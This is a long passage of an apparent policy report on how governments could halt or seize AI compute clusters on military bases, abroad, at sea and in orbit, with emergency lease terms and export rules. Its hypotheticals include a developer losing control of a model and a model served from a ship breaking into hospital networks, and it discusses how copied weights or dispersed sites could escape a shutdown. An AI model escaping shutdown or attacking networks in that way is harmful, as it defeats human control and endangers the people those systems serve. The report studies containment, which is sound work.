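#### Gates and guards

Having a cluster on a military base helps the government most by letting it control physical access. The base commander can close the gate and cancel passes within minutes. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's decision to bar a private cafeteria company's cook from a weapons factory in Washington without a hearing. A commander could probably keep out a data center's technicians in the same way. Soldiers can do this as part of guarding their own base, but federal law generally prohibits them from enforcing civilian law elsewhere. Removing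 the technicians wouldn't stop a training run that engineers control remotely, however, and the Army would soon need them back if it wanted to use the cluster.

The Air Force plans to give up much of this advantage. It promises in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* to try to "move the fence" so that workers can reach the data center without going through base security. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, the land on offer there lies around the inside of the base's perimeter, so moving the fence may be fairly easy. The data center would then be about as easy to enter as one on private land.

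In the November round, the Army's first preference is for hardened, isolated campuses that meet the federal standard for Top Secret work. Its second is for large commercial AI sites. An official planning to enter a cluster on a base would need to know whether it is inside or outside the base's fence.

#### Power that the base also needs

The Army won't consider a data center on a base unless the company also builds a power plant. The plant must be able to restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid failure and sustain it for at least 14 days. If officials shut down the plant to stop an AI system, they could leave the base without backup power. The designers could avoid this by giving the data center its own breakers, so that officials could cut its power without affecting the base.

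The Air Force asks for first refusal on a tenant's power during a grid outage. This could take electricity away from a cluster, but an official couldn't use it to stop a model while the grid is working.

#### State authority and federal enclaves

Some bases are federal enclaves. The Constitution lets Congress take exclusive authority over land that the government acquires with a state's consent for forts, arsenals and similar uses. State laws passed after the transfer generally don't apply there unless Congress allows it, and state police usually need federal agreement to act. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that Louisiana couldn't tax an oil company's equipment at Barksdale Air Force Base because the land was an enclave. A data center tenant probably wouldn't get the same exemption, because section 2667 lets state and local governments tax its interest in the property.

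Much federal land is not an enclave. Since 1940 the government has had to accept jurisdiction formally. Where it hasn't, the government is mostly an ordinary landowner, and state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. One base can include parcels of both kinds because the government bought them at different times. Officials need the records for the particular parcel before sending anyone in.

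If a governor declared an AI-driven cyberattack a disaster, they probably couldn't commandeer a data center on an enclave or send state police to close it. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reports that local officials already have trouble keeping data centers off bases. With less state and local control, the tenant would face fewer conflicting orders. But if Washington chose not to act, or wanted the cluster kept running for the war effort, nobody else could easily step in.

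States would still have some influence through the electricity supply. Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the power agreement for Paducah, and a state could try to use its authority over a utility or pipeline outside the site. Doran and colleagues also note that Army leases require developers to obey applicable state and local law. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* that Congress could go further by requiring state and local approval for these projects. It cites the Clean Air Act, which already subjects federal facilities to state rules.

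### Writing emergency terms into a lease

Airports offer a precedent for emergency clauses. Many American airports stand on former military airfields, which the government handed over on condition that it could use them again in an emergency. One airport lease in Law Insider's contract library (*National Emergencies*) lets the armed forces re-enter temporarily in wartime and other national emergencies, and any payment for the leased premises generally goes to the tenant. Another agreement in the library (*National Emergency*) is subordinate to the federal government's right to take control of the airport for military use.

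Re-entry might be enough for a runway, which the Air Force knows how to use. An AI cluster would need more detailed terms:

- A named official could order the tenant to stop specified computing within hours without ending the lease, and inspectors or cameras could confirm that it had stopped.
- The government could occupy the site for a fixed period at a daily price that the parties had already agreed.
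- The tenant would have to keep a current list of who owns and uses the chips, and put the same emergency terms into its contracts with them.
- The lender would agree in advance that a halt or temporary occupation doesn't count as a default.

Suppose Dunmore's cluster stood on an Army base and Larch lost control of the model it was training there. Under an ordinary lease, the commander could close the gate, but Dunmore might refuse to touch the machines for fear of breaching its contract with Larch. With these terms in both contracts, the official could order Dunmore to switch off Larch's racks that evening. The lease still wouldn't cover a copy of the model at another site.

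These terms combine existing clauses with measures from other sections of the law or earlier proposals. The published proposals for federal sites mostly have other aims. Biden's order came closest to these terms, because it would have given evaluators access to tenants' models. AI Now wants Congress to require public ownership of data centers on federal land, with monthly reports to a federal agency. It would also forbid research there that supports the defense industry or military expansion, which would rule out much of what the Army might want the chips for. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes federal standards for physical security and cybersecurity at AI data centers, including those on private land.

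#### Objections

Emergency terms would make a site harder to finance. Stav Gaon of the investment bank Academy Securities, cited by CoStar, sees risks in long ground leases with periodic rent increases and thinks payment in kind makes a project harder to value. A 60-day halt at a site the size of Abilene could cost about $2.9 billion in lost rent. In return for that risk, a tenant would want compensation, cheaper land, or a clause so narrow that officials could rarely use it. The tenant could instead build on private land, and Doran and colleagues think getting federal land may take too long for data center developers. The government will therefore have the most trouble getting strong terms at the largest clusters, where they would matter most.

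A cluster whose chips are promised to the Army may also be a more attractive target. Iranian media gave suspected military use as the reason for the March strikes on Amazon's data centers. Under the laws of war, an object's intended future use can help make it a lawful target, so a published clause reserving computing for wartime could give an enemy a legal argument for a strike. The risk is smaller in Utah than in Bahrain, because far fewer countries can strike Utah. A base also offers some protection against saboteurs. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, whereas people who work on a base must meet its security requirements.

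Leases could also give the executive branch powers that Congress has never debated. AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* accuses the administration of sidestepping Congress to help the AI industry, and calls for Congress to control any federal money for data centers. Emergency clauses raise the same concern, since a secretary could negotiate a kill switch with a handful of tenants while the AI Kill Switch Act was still waiting for a vote. Congress could address this by writing the standard terms itself, including who may use them and when they expire. Without such a law, a tenant's main protection is refusing to sign, and it will have much less power to resist new demands after it has built a $44 billion cluster on the Army's land.

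## Clusters in foreign countries

A government that wants to stop or use a cluster in another country has to act through a company, the supply of chips, or the host country. OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, for example, and no American official can shut it within minutes the way an Army commander can close the gate on a tenant in Utah.

Under international law, both the host country and the operator's home country can claim authority over such a site. The host may regulate what happens on its territory (the territorial principle), and the home country may regulate its citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). But the host has a great advantage in enforcement. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, an international court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The US government can order Oracle's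 executives in the United States to switch off servers in Abu Dhabi and punish them if they refuse, but it can't send marshals to switch off the servers without the host's permission.

A host country can sometimes defeat an order from the home country. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the Fruehauf Corporation to have its French subsidiary cancel a sale of truck trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris, and the judges put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary for three months so that it could deliver the trailers. A host would find it harder to protect a training run this way, because the parent company could end the run remotely before a local judge heard about the order.

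### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2025) estimated how often the nationality principle could give a foreign government a claim over a data center. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries with the AI search tool Perplexity, followed up in industry databases, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran a data center or provided cloud services from it. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity because few owners publish how many chips they have.

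| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's own | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the foreign projects, but these accounted for almost half of the total value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of the value was about 75 percent. An outside estimate put 54 percent of the world's computing capacity in the United States. Richardson and colleagues add 48 percent of the remaining capacity, based on the American share of foreign projects by value, and calculate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the total.

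That figure is a rough estimate. More than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator, public information on Chinese projects is scarce, and the figure counts planned sites the same as working ones. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi cluster was announced.

Richardson and colleagues caution that claiming jurisdiction over a data center is different from controlling it, which depends on a government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. They expect Washington would have to negotiate its claims with host countries, as it has since the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that can make American companies hand over data they store abroad. A halt order would probably meet more resistance than a demand for data, because it could shut down services that the host's own hospitals and ministries use, while handing over a copy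 of a file leaves the data center working.

### Stargate UAE

The Abu Dhabi cluster, Stargate UAE, is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names the Emirati company G42 as leader of the consortium. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). An American official seeking G42's help would therefore also be dealing with the UAE government.

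G42 probably owns the chips, which OpenAI will use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that American companies would operate the campus's data centers. At this one, that presumably means OpenAI and Oracle, but it isn't publicly known whose staff will control the server rooms at night. Emergency planners should find out, because those staff could refuse an order from the American or Emirati government.

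In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts as expected, not yet running.

Exporting advanced American chips to the UAE requires a license. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. If each chip used as much power as those at Abilene, 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the first stage's capacity. G42 and its partners need further licenses to fill the rest. As part of the wider deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

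Washington and Abu Dhabi could each stop different things at a working cluster:

| Aim | Washington | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| End a training run | Order OpenAI or Oracle to end it remotely | Cut the power, or have G42 shut down the servers |
| Stop serving an OpenAI model | Order OpenAI to withdraw it worldwide | Stop only the copies in the UAE |
| Use the chips | Ask G42 | Take the site, then find a model and people to run it |
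| Secure the weights | Order OpenAI to delete the copies at the site | Seize the storage, which may be encrypted |
| Prevent expansion | Refuse more chip licenses | Refuse land, permits or electricity |

If the American and Emirati governments disagreed about a halt, OpenAI could save a copy of the weights in the United States and delete the ones in Abu Dhabi, but only while it still had network access to the site, which G42 could cut off. G42 could also run a freely available model on its chips after OpenAI left, so an American order might stop OpenAI's work without stopping the cluster.

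Abu Dhabi has a simpler way to halt the site, because its government controls the local utilities. The completed campus could draw as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. An ordinary electricity shortage could therefore give the government a reason to cut off the campus, since it would have to choose between the campus and its other customers.

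### What the home country can do from a distance

An order to the home country's companies works fastest. Anthropic withdrew its two models everywhere within five hours of Lutnick's letter in June 2026. The home country can send the same kind of order to a chip owner or cloud company whose staff can log in remotely. The Defense Production Act is much less useful because a rated order doesn't bind a foreign company outside the United States. The Army would need an agreement with G42 or its government to borrow G42's chips.

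Companies sometimes cut off foreign customers without being ordered to. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days, although India had not sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A host government could use a similar lawsuit to get a service back, but a week's interruption might be enough for a home country trying to contain a model.

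Withholding new chips, spare parts and software support takes much longer to work. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and chips can keep running without the company's authorization. But parts fail often in a large cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, many of them from faulty chips or memory. An operator without spares would lose capacity over months. Refusing support might eventually make a foreign cluster hard to use, but it would do almost nothing in the first week of an emergency.

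#### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could show whether someone had moved chips out of the country named in their license. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A chip moved from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai would take at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi.

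Nvidia has developed optional location software. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that one Senate proposal would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips. For now, investigators often have to visit a site, which requires the host country's help. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore police in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still ongoing in November 2026.

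A location check also can't identify who is using a chip. Chinese labs have been renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and all of those chips could pass the check because they stay in the data centers.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American export controls let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, reaffirmed in 2014. A new rule that took effect on November 19 extends the controls to large rentals. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

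The requirement applies to the chips, wherever they are. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The same applies to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for comparing chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, as would roughly four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which use more powerful chips. Either amount is a tiny fraction of a frontier training cluster.

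Several linked data centers count as one. The rule also covers a later change of use, so an operator can't buy chips for European customers and then switch them to a Chinese lab. Because the requirement is tied to the chips, it applies to a Thai or Malaysian operator as well as an American one. But the US government has few ways to punish a foreign operator that ignores it. Data centers already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

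The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China and similar countries must now identify their users. If operators comply, American officials will know much more about who uses sites like the one in Johor.

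#### Chinese labs that train abroad

In a July post on X, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment.

According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but one source thought the rule could delay it into 2027. Another reason for the delay is that American developers have become better at stopping Chinese labs from training on their models' answers.

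The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects that Chinese labs may train their models at home and serve them from abroad. The rule would encourage this because a large training run needs linked chips, while a lab might serve users from several small, unlinked sites that each stay under the threshold.

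The rule may therefore slow Chinese training but also make it harder for outsiders to stop. If Moonshot lost control of a model in Thailand, American officials could ask the Thai government to cut the power, or threaten the operator's future chip supply. In Inner Mongolia, they would have to rely on the Chinese government. Ninety days is far too long for an emergency in either country, so American officials would have to rely on phone calls instead of the rule.

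### What can go wrong in the host country

#### State control

In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse major management decisions at Nexperia for a year. Nexperia is a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Karremans used a 1952 law on the availability of goods that no minister had used before. The government didn't take Wingtech's shares in Nexperia or occupy the factories. Days later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all of those shares under an independent manager.

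The Dutch government said it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. American pressure may also have contributed to its decision to intervene. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to avoid US export restrictions. The US government can thus influence a company abroad by persuading the host government to act.

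China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures stayed in place.

A host country could take over an AI cluster's management just as quickly and keep the cluster running with its existing staff. But the Netherlands controlled Nexperia's head office and still couldn't get the company's chips packaged. Similarly, if the UAE took control of Stargate UAE, it would still depend on OpenAI for new models and on Nvidia for new chips.

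#### Permits and power

A host country can also put pressure on a cluster without claiming control over the company. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12 percent of the projects they studied. The most common causes were political or regulatory trouble in the host country and shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. The rate was 30 percent in Malaysia and 25 percent in the Netherlands, where environmental rules repeatedly delayed projects.

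During an electricity shortage in January 2022, Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off power to the country's cryptocurrency miners for the last week of the month. Kazakhstan had recently hosted about 18 percent of the world's bitcoin mining, second only to the United States. A government that wanted to pressure an AI developer could cut power to its data centers in the same way and call it an energy measure.

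A host government's threat to seize or halt a cluster is stronger when the cluster is training a model than when it is serving users. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the hardest kind of AI work to move. A developer could switch its users to data centers in another country within hours, but might wait months for another site large enough to continue a frontier training run.

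#### Military attack

The Iranian strikes of March 2026 did lasting damage to Amazon's cloud business in the Gulf. Six months later, the company announced that it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its three UAE "availability zones", which are groups of data centers with separate power and networks. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in more than one zone, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The Straits Times reports only one damaged data center in Bahrain, so published accounts of the damage there may conflict.

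Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other regions. Those with no copy elsewhere lost their data permanently. A developer training a model in the Gulf could avoid such a loss by regularly saving the unfinished weights in another country, but it would then have to guard a second copy.

Amazon's damaged sites aren't known to have included a frontier training cluster, but Iran has threatened one. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed the location of Stargate UAE. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack.

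The UAE is now revising its plans for the campus, six people told Reuters. The first stage would continue with extra protection, while the rest would probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Dispersal would make the campus harder to destroy but also harder to halt from outside, because anyone trying to halt it would have to deal with several power supplies and entrances.

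### What the owner could recover

If a host country seizes a cluster, an investment treaty may let the foreign owner claim compensation before an international tribunal. The tribunal can order the state to pay, but the owner is very unlikely to get the site back in time to matter. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007. A tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, and Venezuela's attempt to annul the award failed only in January 2025. Every chip in a seized cluster would be obsolete by the end of a dispute that long.

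The owner must also be covered by an investment treaty. The United States has one with Bahrain but none with the UAE, so an American company at Stargate UAE would have to rely on its contracts, on local law, or on a treaty between the UAE and a third country where the company has a subsidiary. If G42 owns the chips, it can't bring a claim as a foreign investor against its own government.

Compensation for war damage is harder to recover when the host government didn't cause it. Amazon would have to show that Bahrain had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data center. In 1987 Sri Lankan forces destroyed a shrimp farm partly owned by a Hong Kong company during an operation against rebels. The company claimed about $8 million, and in 1990 a tribunal awarded it $460,000. A claim over damage by an Iranian drone would probably be weaker, because the host's own forces didn't cause it.

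Political risk insurance can pay sooner, though no policy would recover stolen model weights. It covers losses from expropriation and, if the owner buys that coverage, from war, which ordinary property insurance usually excludes. But insurers commonly wait six months to a year before treating a seizure as permanent, and they limit how much they will cover. The US government's development finance agency has offered up to $1 billion per project and gives priority to countries poorer than the UAE. Stargate UAE is expected to cost $30 billion, so its owners would have to combine many policies or bear most of the risk themselves.

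### China as host

China's largest known clusters are in the north, including ByteDance's probable site at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Horinger, both in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba has another at Zhangbei, in neighboring Hebei. Chinese companies own the chips and run the buildings, so no foreign government can claim jurisdiction over the clusters under the nationality principle.

Governments have little control over their own countries' cloud brands in China. Chinese rules require local companies to operate the services, and a subsidiary of VNET, the landlord at Bayin Ulanqab, runs Microsoft's Azure cloud in China. Microsoft would have to carry out any US government order about that service through the subsidiary, which the Chinese government could forbid to comply.

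The Chinese state has broad powers over these sites. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments at county level and above requisition equipment, facilities and premises in an emergency. They must return the property afterwards and pay compensation. A 2010 law on defense mobilization allows requisition during a war or a threat to national security. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work. An owner that objected would have little chance of winning a ruling like *Youngstown*, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

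China has shown that it can shut down computing sites quickly. On June 18, 2021, officials in Sichuan province ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines within two days. Inner Mongolia had ordered its mines to close that spring. By July, Cambridge University researchers could detect almost no bitcoin mining in China, but within months they again traced about a fifth of the world's total to the country, evidently because some miners had gone into hiding. A frontier cluster would be much harder to hide, so Beijing could probably halt the country's largest training runs within a day or two. Finding every small site that served a copied model would take longer.

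Outsiders could do very little to seize or halt clusters in China without its cooperation. They could refuse to sell China more chips, but that would only slow the next cluster. SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is more than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw today. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for the chips that the United States lets companies sell to China. For example, the buyer must screen its remote users, but American officials have no easy way to check that it does.

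Sanctions on a company like ByteDance could cost it a lot of money, but they wouldn't switch off its servers. A foreign government could also try to disable a Chinese cluster with a cyberattack, sabotage or a missile, at the risk of starting a war.

If developers lost control of an AI system in China, persuasion might work better than any of this. China would have its own reasons to stop a system that threatened its networks, and its national emergency plan already covers AI security incidents. A foreign government could offer technical evidence and ask for proof of a shutdown. Satellite images might show whether the cooling equipment had stopped, but not whether someone had copied the weights first. If China wanted to keep a powerful system running for military use, a request would probably fail.

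### Should developers build abroad?

The Gulf states can offer a developer land, electricity and government money, while developers wait years to connect American sites to the grid. A site abroad also gives the developer somewhere else to run its models if an American state loses power or bans its data center. A local cluster gives the UAE computing that doesn't depend entirely on cables to another continent.

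There is also a strategic argument for building in the Gulf. If American companies refuse, its governments may turn to Chinese suppliers, and Washington would lose the influence that comes with operating the sites. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could become more important to American AI policy as other countries find substitutes for American chips. They see this as a reason to encourage American companies to keep running data centers in strategic locations. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China shows that access to American chips can win concessions. But the United States has most of that influence before the chips arrive, and a host with a finished cluster has less reason to keep its promises.

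The case against building abroad is strongest for frontier training. The unfinished weights would be in buildings another government can enter, and a disputed halt could turn into a diplomatic crisis while the model was still running. In a war, the Army would have no legal power to take over the chips. An American president can still order an American developer to stop, but has much less chance of physically enforcing the order if the company refuses or its controls fail.

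Serving users from a foreign cluster carries less risk than training models there, because the developer can move the users to other sites and, with enough notice, delete its models from the cluster. Theft of finished weights would still be serious, so the developer might need to keep its newest models at home. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If the cluster is mostly used for that, OpenAI could lose the site without losing a training run, but an American order to shut it down would disrupt the work of the Emirati government, whose help Washington would need.

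## Clusters at sea and in orbit

Unlike a cluster in Abu Dhabi or Inner Mongolia, chips on the high seas or in orbit have no host government that can send officials to the site. In October 2023, as President Biden was issuing his executive order on AI, an outfit called Del Complex announced barges that would each carry 10,000 H100 chips in international waters, supposedly beyond the reach of regulators. Del Complex was the work of an artist, Sterling Crispin, but International Law Blog's *Floating sovereign tech island paradises* (2023) treated the barges as a serious legal problem. Companies have since put real chips under the sea and in orbit, mostly to get electricity and cooling rather than to avoid the law.

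### What is working and what is only planned

| Project | Built or launched by early December 2026 | Planned or filed for |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Lingang (undersea) | 24 MW, about 2,000 servers | Demonstration project |
| Panthalassa (floating) | Pilot factory in Oregon, unfinished when last reported | Wave-powered nodes that serve models |
| Starcloud (orbit) | One satellite with one H100 | Two 8 kW satellites in 2027; eventually 88,000 satellites and 20 GW |
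| ADA Space, China (orbit) | 12 small satellites in May 2025, eight more in October 2026 | 2,800 satellites, 400 of them for training |
| Xingshu, Shanghai (orbit) | First satellites unveiled in July 2026 | 14 test satellites, then a network of 150 |
| SpaceX Starmind (orbit) | None | First launches in late 2027; up to one million satellites |

The Shanghai site is by far the largest working system in the table. It lies 10 meters underwater, about 10 kilometers offshore, and draws power from a nearby wind farm, according to *World’s first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (Ammon News, 2026). Its 24 megawatts are about 2 percent of what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw. The server count comes from *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (Knapp, 2026). Even if every server held eight chips as good as an H100, the site would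 have about 16,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what the largest known site on land had in August 2024.

The systems in orbit are tiny. China's first 12 computing satellites can together perform 5 quadrillion operations per second, Space Insider reports. If those are 8-bit operations, the usual measure for such chips, the whole group has the computing power of two or three H100s. The eight satellites launched in October are meant to test training (Deng, 2026, *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*). Chinese testers have since published results, but "training in orbit" can refer to very small models. Starcloud, for example, used its single H100 to train nanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use to learn how such models work.

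SpaceX has the largest plans for computing in orbit but no computing satellites yet. On November 25 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use, authorized SpaceX to operate up to one million of these satellites. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040. Elon Musk intends to start in the last quarter of 2027, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX to put Nvidia AI chips in orbit*.

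Each satellite would carry 72 Nvidia chips, as many as one standard rack on the ground. SpaceX's *Starmind* puts the average computing load at 120 kilowatts per satellite, so matching Colossus 2 would take more than 10,000 of them. The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026) notes that SpaceX needs its Starship rocket to launch that many, and that no Starship had flown twice by August. Amazon, which is building a competing satellite network, called Starmind a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" in a petition quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026).

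Even a large fleet would be better at serving models than at training them. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* points out that training clusters need extremely tight networking, which scattered ocean nodes don't have. The laser terminals Starcloud has ordered carry up to 25 gigabits per second, while a single chip in a training cluster on land often has 400. So for the next few years, the realistic worry is that someone will run a copied model at sea or in orbit, not that they will train a frontier model there.

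### Who has authority at sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the ocean into zones. The United States never joined the convention but accepts most of its rules on these zones as customary law.

| Zone | Distance from the coast | Fixed data center | Foreign ship carrying chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) | Coastal state | Coastal state, though ships may pass through peacefully |
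| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | Coastal state | Mostly the flag state, where the owner registered the ship |
| High seas | Beyond that | Unsettled; probably the state that registered or authorized it | Flag state |

China has the same authority over the Shanghai site as it has over a building in the city. The Israeli security research institute INSS (2026) recommends "maritime AI clusters" in territorial waters as a way for a state to keep computing under its own control.

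Moving a fixed site 100 kilometers offshore would do little to reduce the coastal state's control over it. In its exclusive economic zone, a coastal state has the sole right to authorize and regulate installations built for economic purposes, and its laws apply on them. It also controls energy production from water and wind in the zone. A Panthalassa node can propel itself and might count as a ship, but it would probably still need the coastal state's permission to harvest wave energy there.

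Who has authority over a computing cluster on the high seas depends on whether the structure carrying it is a ship. An International Law Blog post argues that a barge able to navigate might be one, in which case only its flag state would normally have authority over it. It is less clear who has authority over a platform that isn't a ship. Hutchins (2021), who studied energy installations on the high seas, finds that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not address them and that regulation by flag states is insufficient.

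#### When another state may board

A warship may stop and board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if its commander reasonably suspects one of five things: that the ship is engaged in piracy, that it is engaged in slave trading, that it is making unauthorized broadcasts to the public, that it has no nationality, or that it secretly has the warship's nationality. Running a dangerous AI model isn't on the list, and the broadcasting ground would be hard to apply because a model answers each user separately.

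A state can also board a foreign ship if the flag state consents or the UN Security Council authorizes it. A coastal state can chase and board a ship that broke its laws in its waters. A government could claim self-defense if the ship was the source of an armed attack, though it would have to show that a cyberattack was serious enough to count as one. Nobody may board another state's warship, or a government ship on noncommercial service, without that state's consent.

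Governments can also agree in advance on terms for boarding ships. Under a 2004 agreement, the United States can ask Liberia for permission to board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, and if Liberia doesn't answer within two hours, it is deemed to have consented. The agreement doesn't cover computing, but a similar one could.

#### A halt on the high seas

Suppose Dunmore, the American operator in the earlier examples, puts 20,000 H100-equivalents on a Liberian-registered ship 300 nautical miles off California. Larch serves a model from the ship over a satellite link, and the model begins breaking into hospital networks.

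American officials would start with Larch and Dunmore, whose staff on land can shut the servers down over the same link. Liberia has authority over the ship itself and could tell the captain to turn off the generators. If the ship had no crew, the people steering it would be in a control center on land, possibly in a third country. Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, examine how a flag state's authority might extend to them.

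If everyone ignored the orders, officials could have the satellite company disconnect the ship. The chips would keep running, but the model could no longer reach the hospitals. The cutoff would work within minutes if the company was American but might not work at all if it was Chinese.

Taking the ship would be slower. A Coast Guard cutter making 20 knots would need 15 hours to arrive and would then need Liberia's consent to board. Liberia could instead strike the ship from its register, which would make the ship stateless and allow any navy to board it. Even without a boarding, Dunmore would eventually run out of fuel. Generators supplying 20 megawatts burn roughly 100 tonnes a day, so a ship carrying 3,000 tonnes could last about a month without a delivery.

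### Who has authority in orbit

No state can claim territory in space, but every satellite is supposed to be under some state's authority. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and continually supervise it. Mondaq's *Off-World Compute, Earthly Laws* applies these rules to orbital data centers and notes that the state is also liable for damage.

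JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) warns of "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond the reach of any subpoena, because a court on Earth can't seize a server in orbit and the launching state has no duty to enforce other countries' privacy laws. This is a problem for a German regulator facing an American satellite, but the argument is weak when applied to the American government, which can order the satellite's owner to switch it off.

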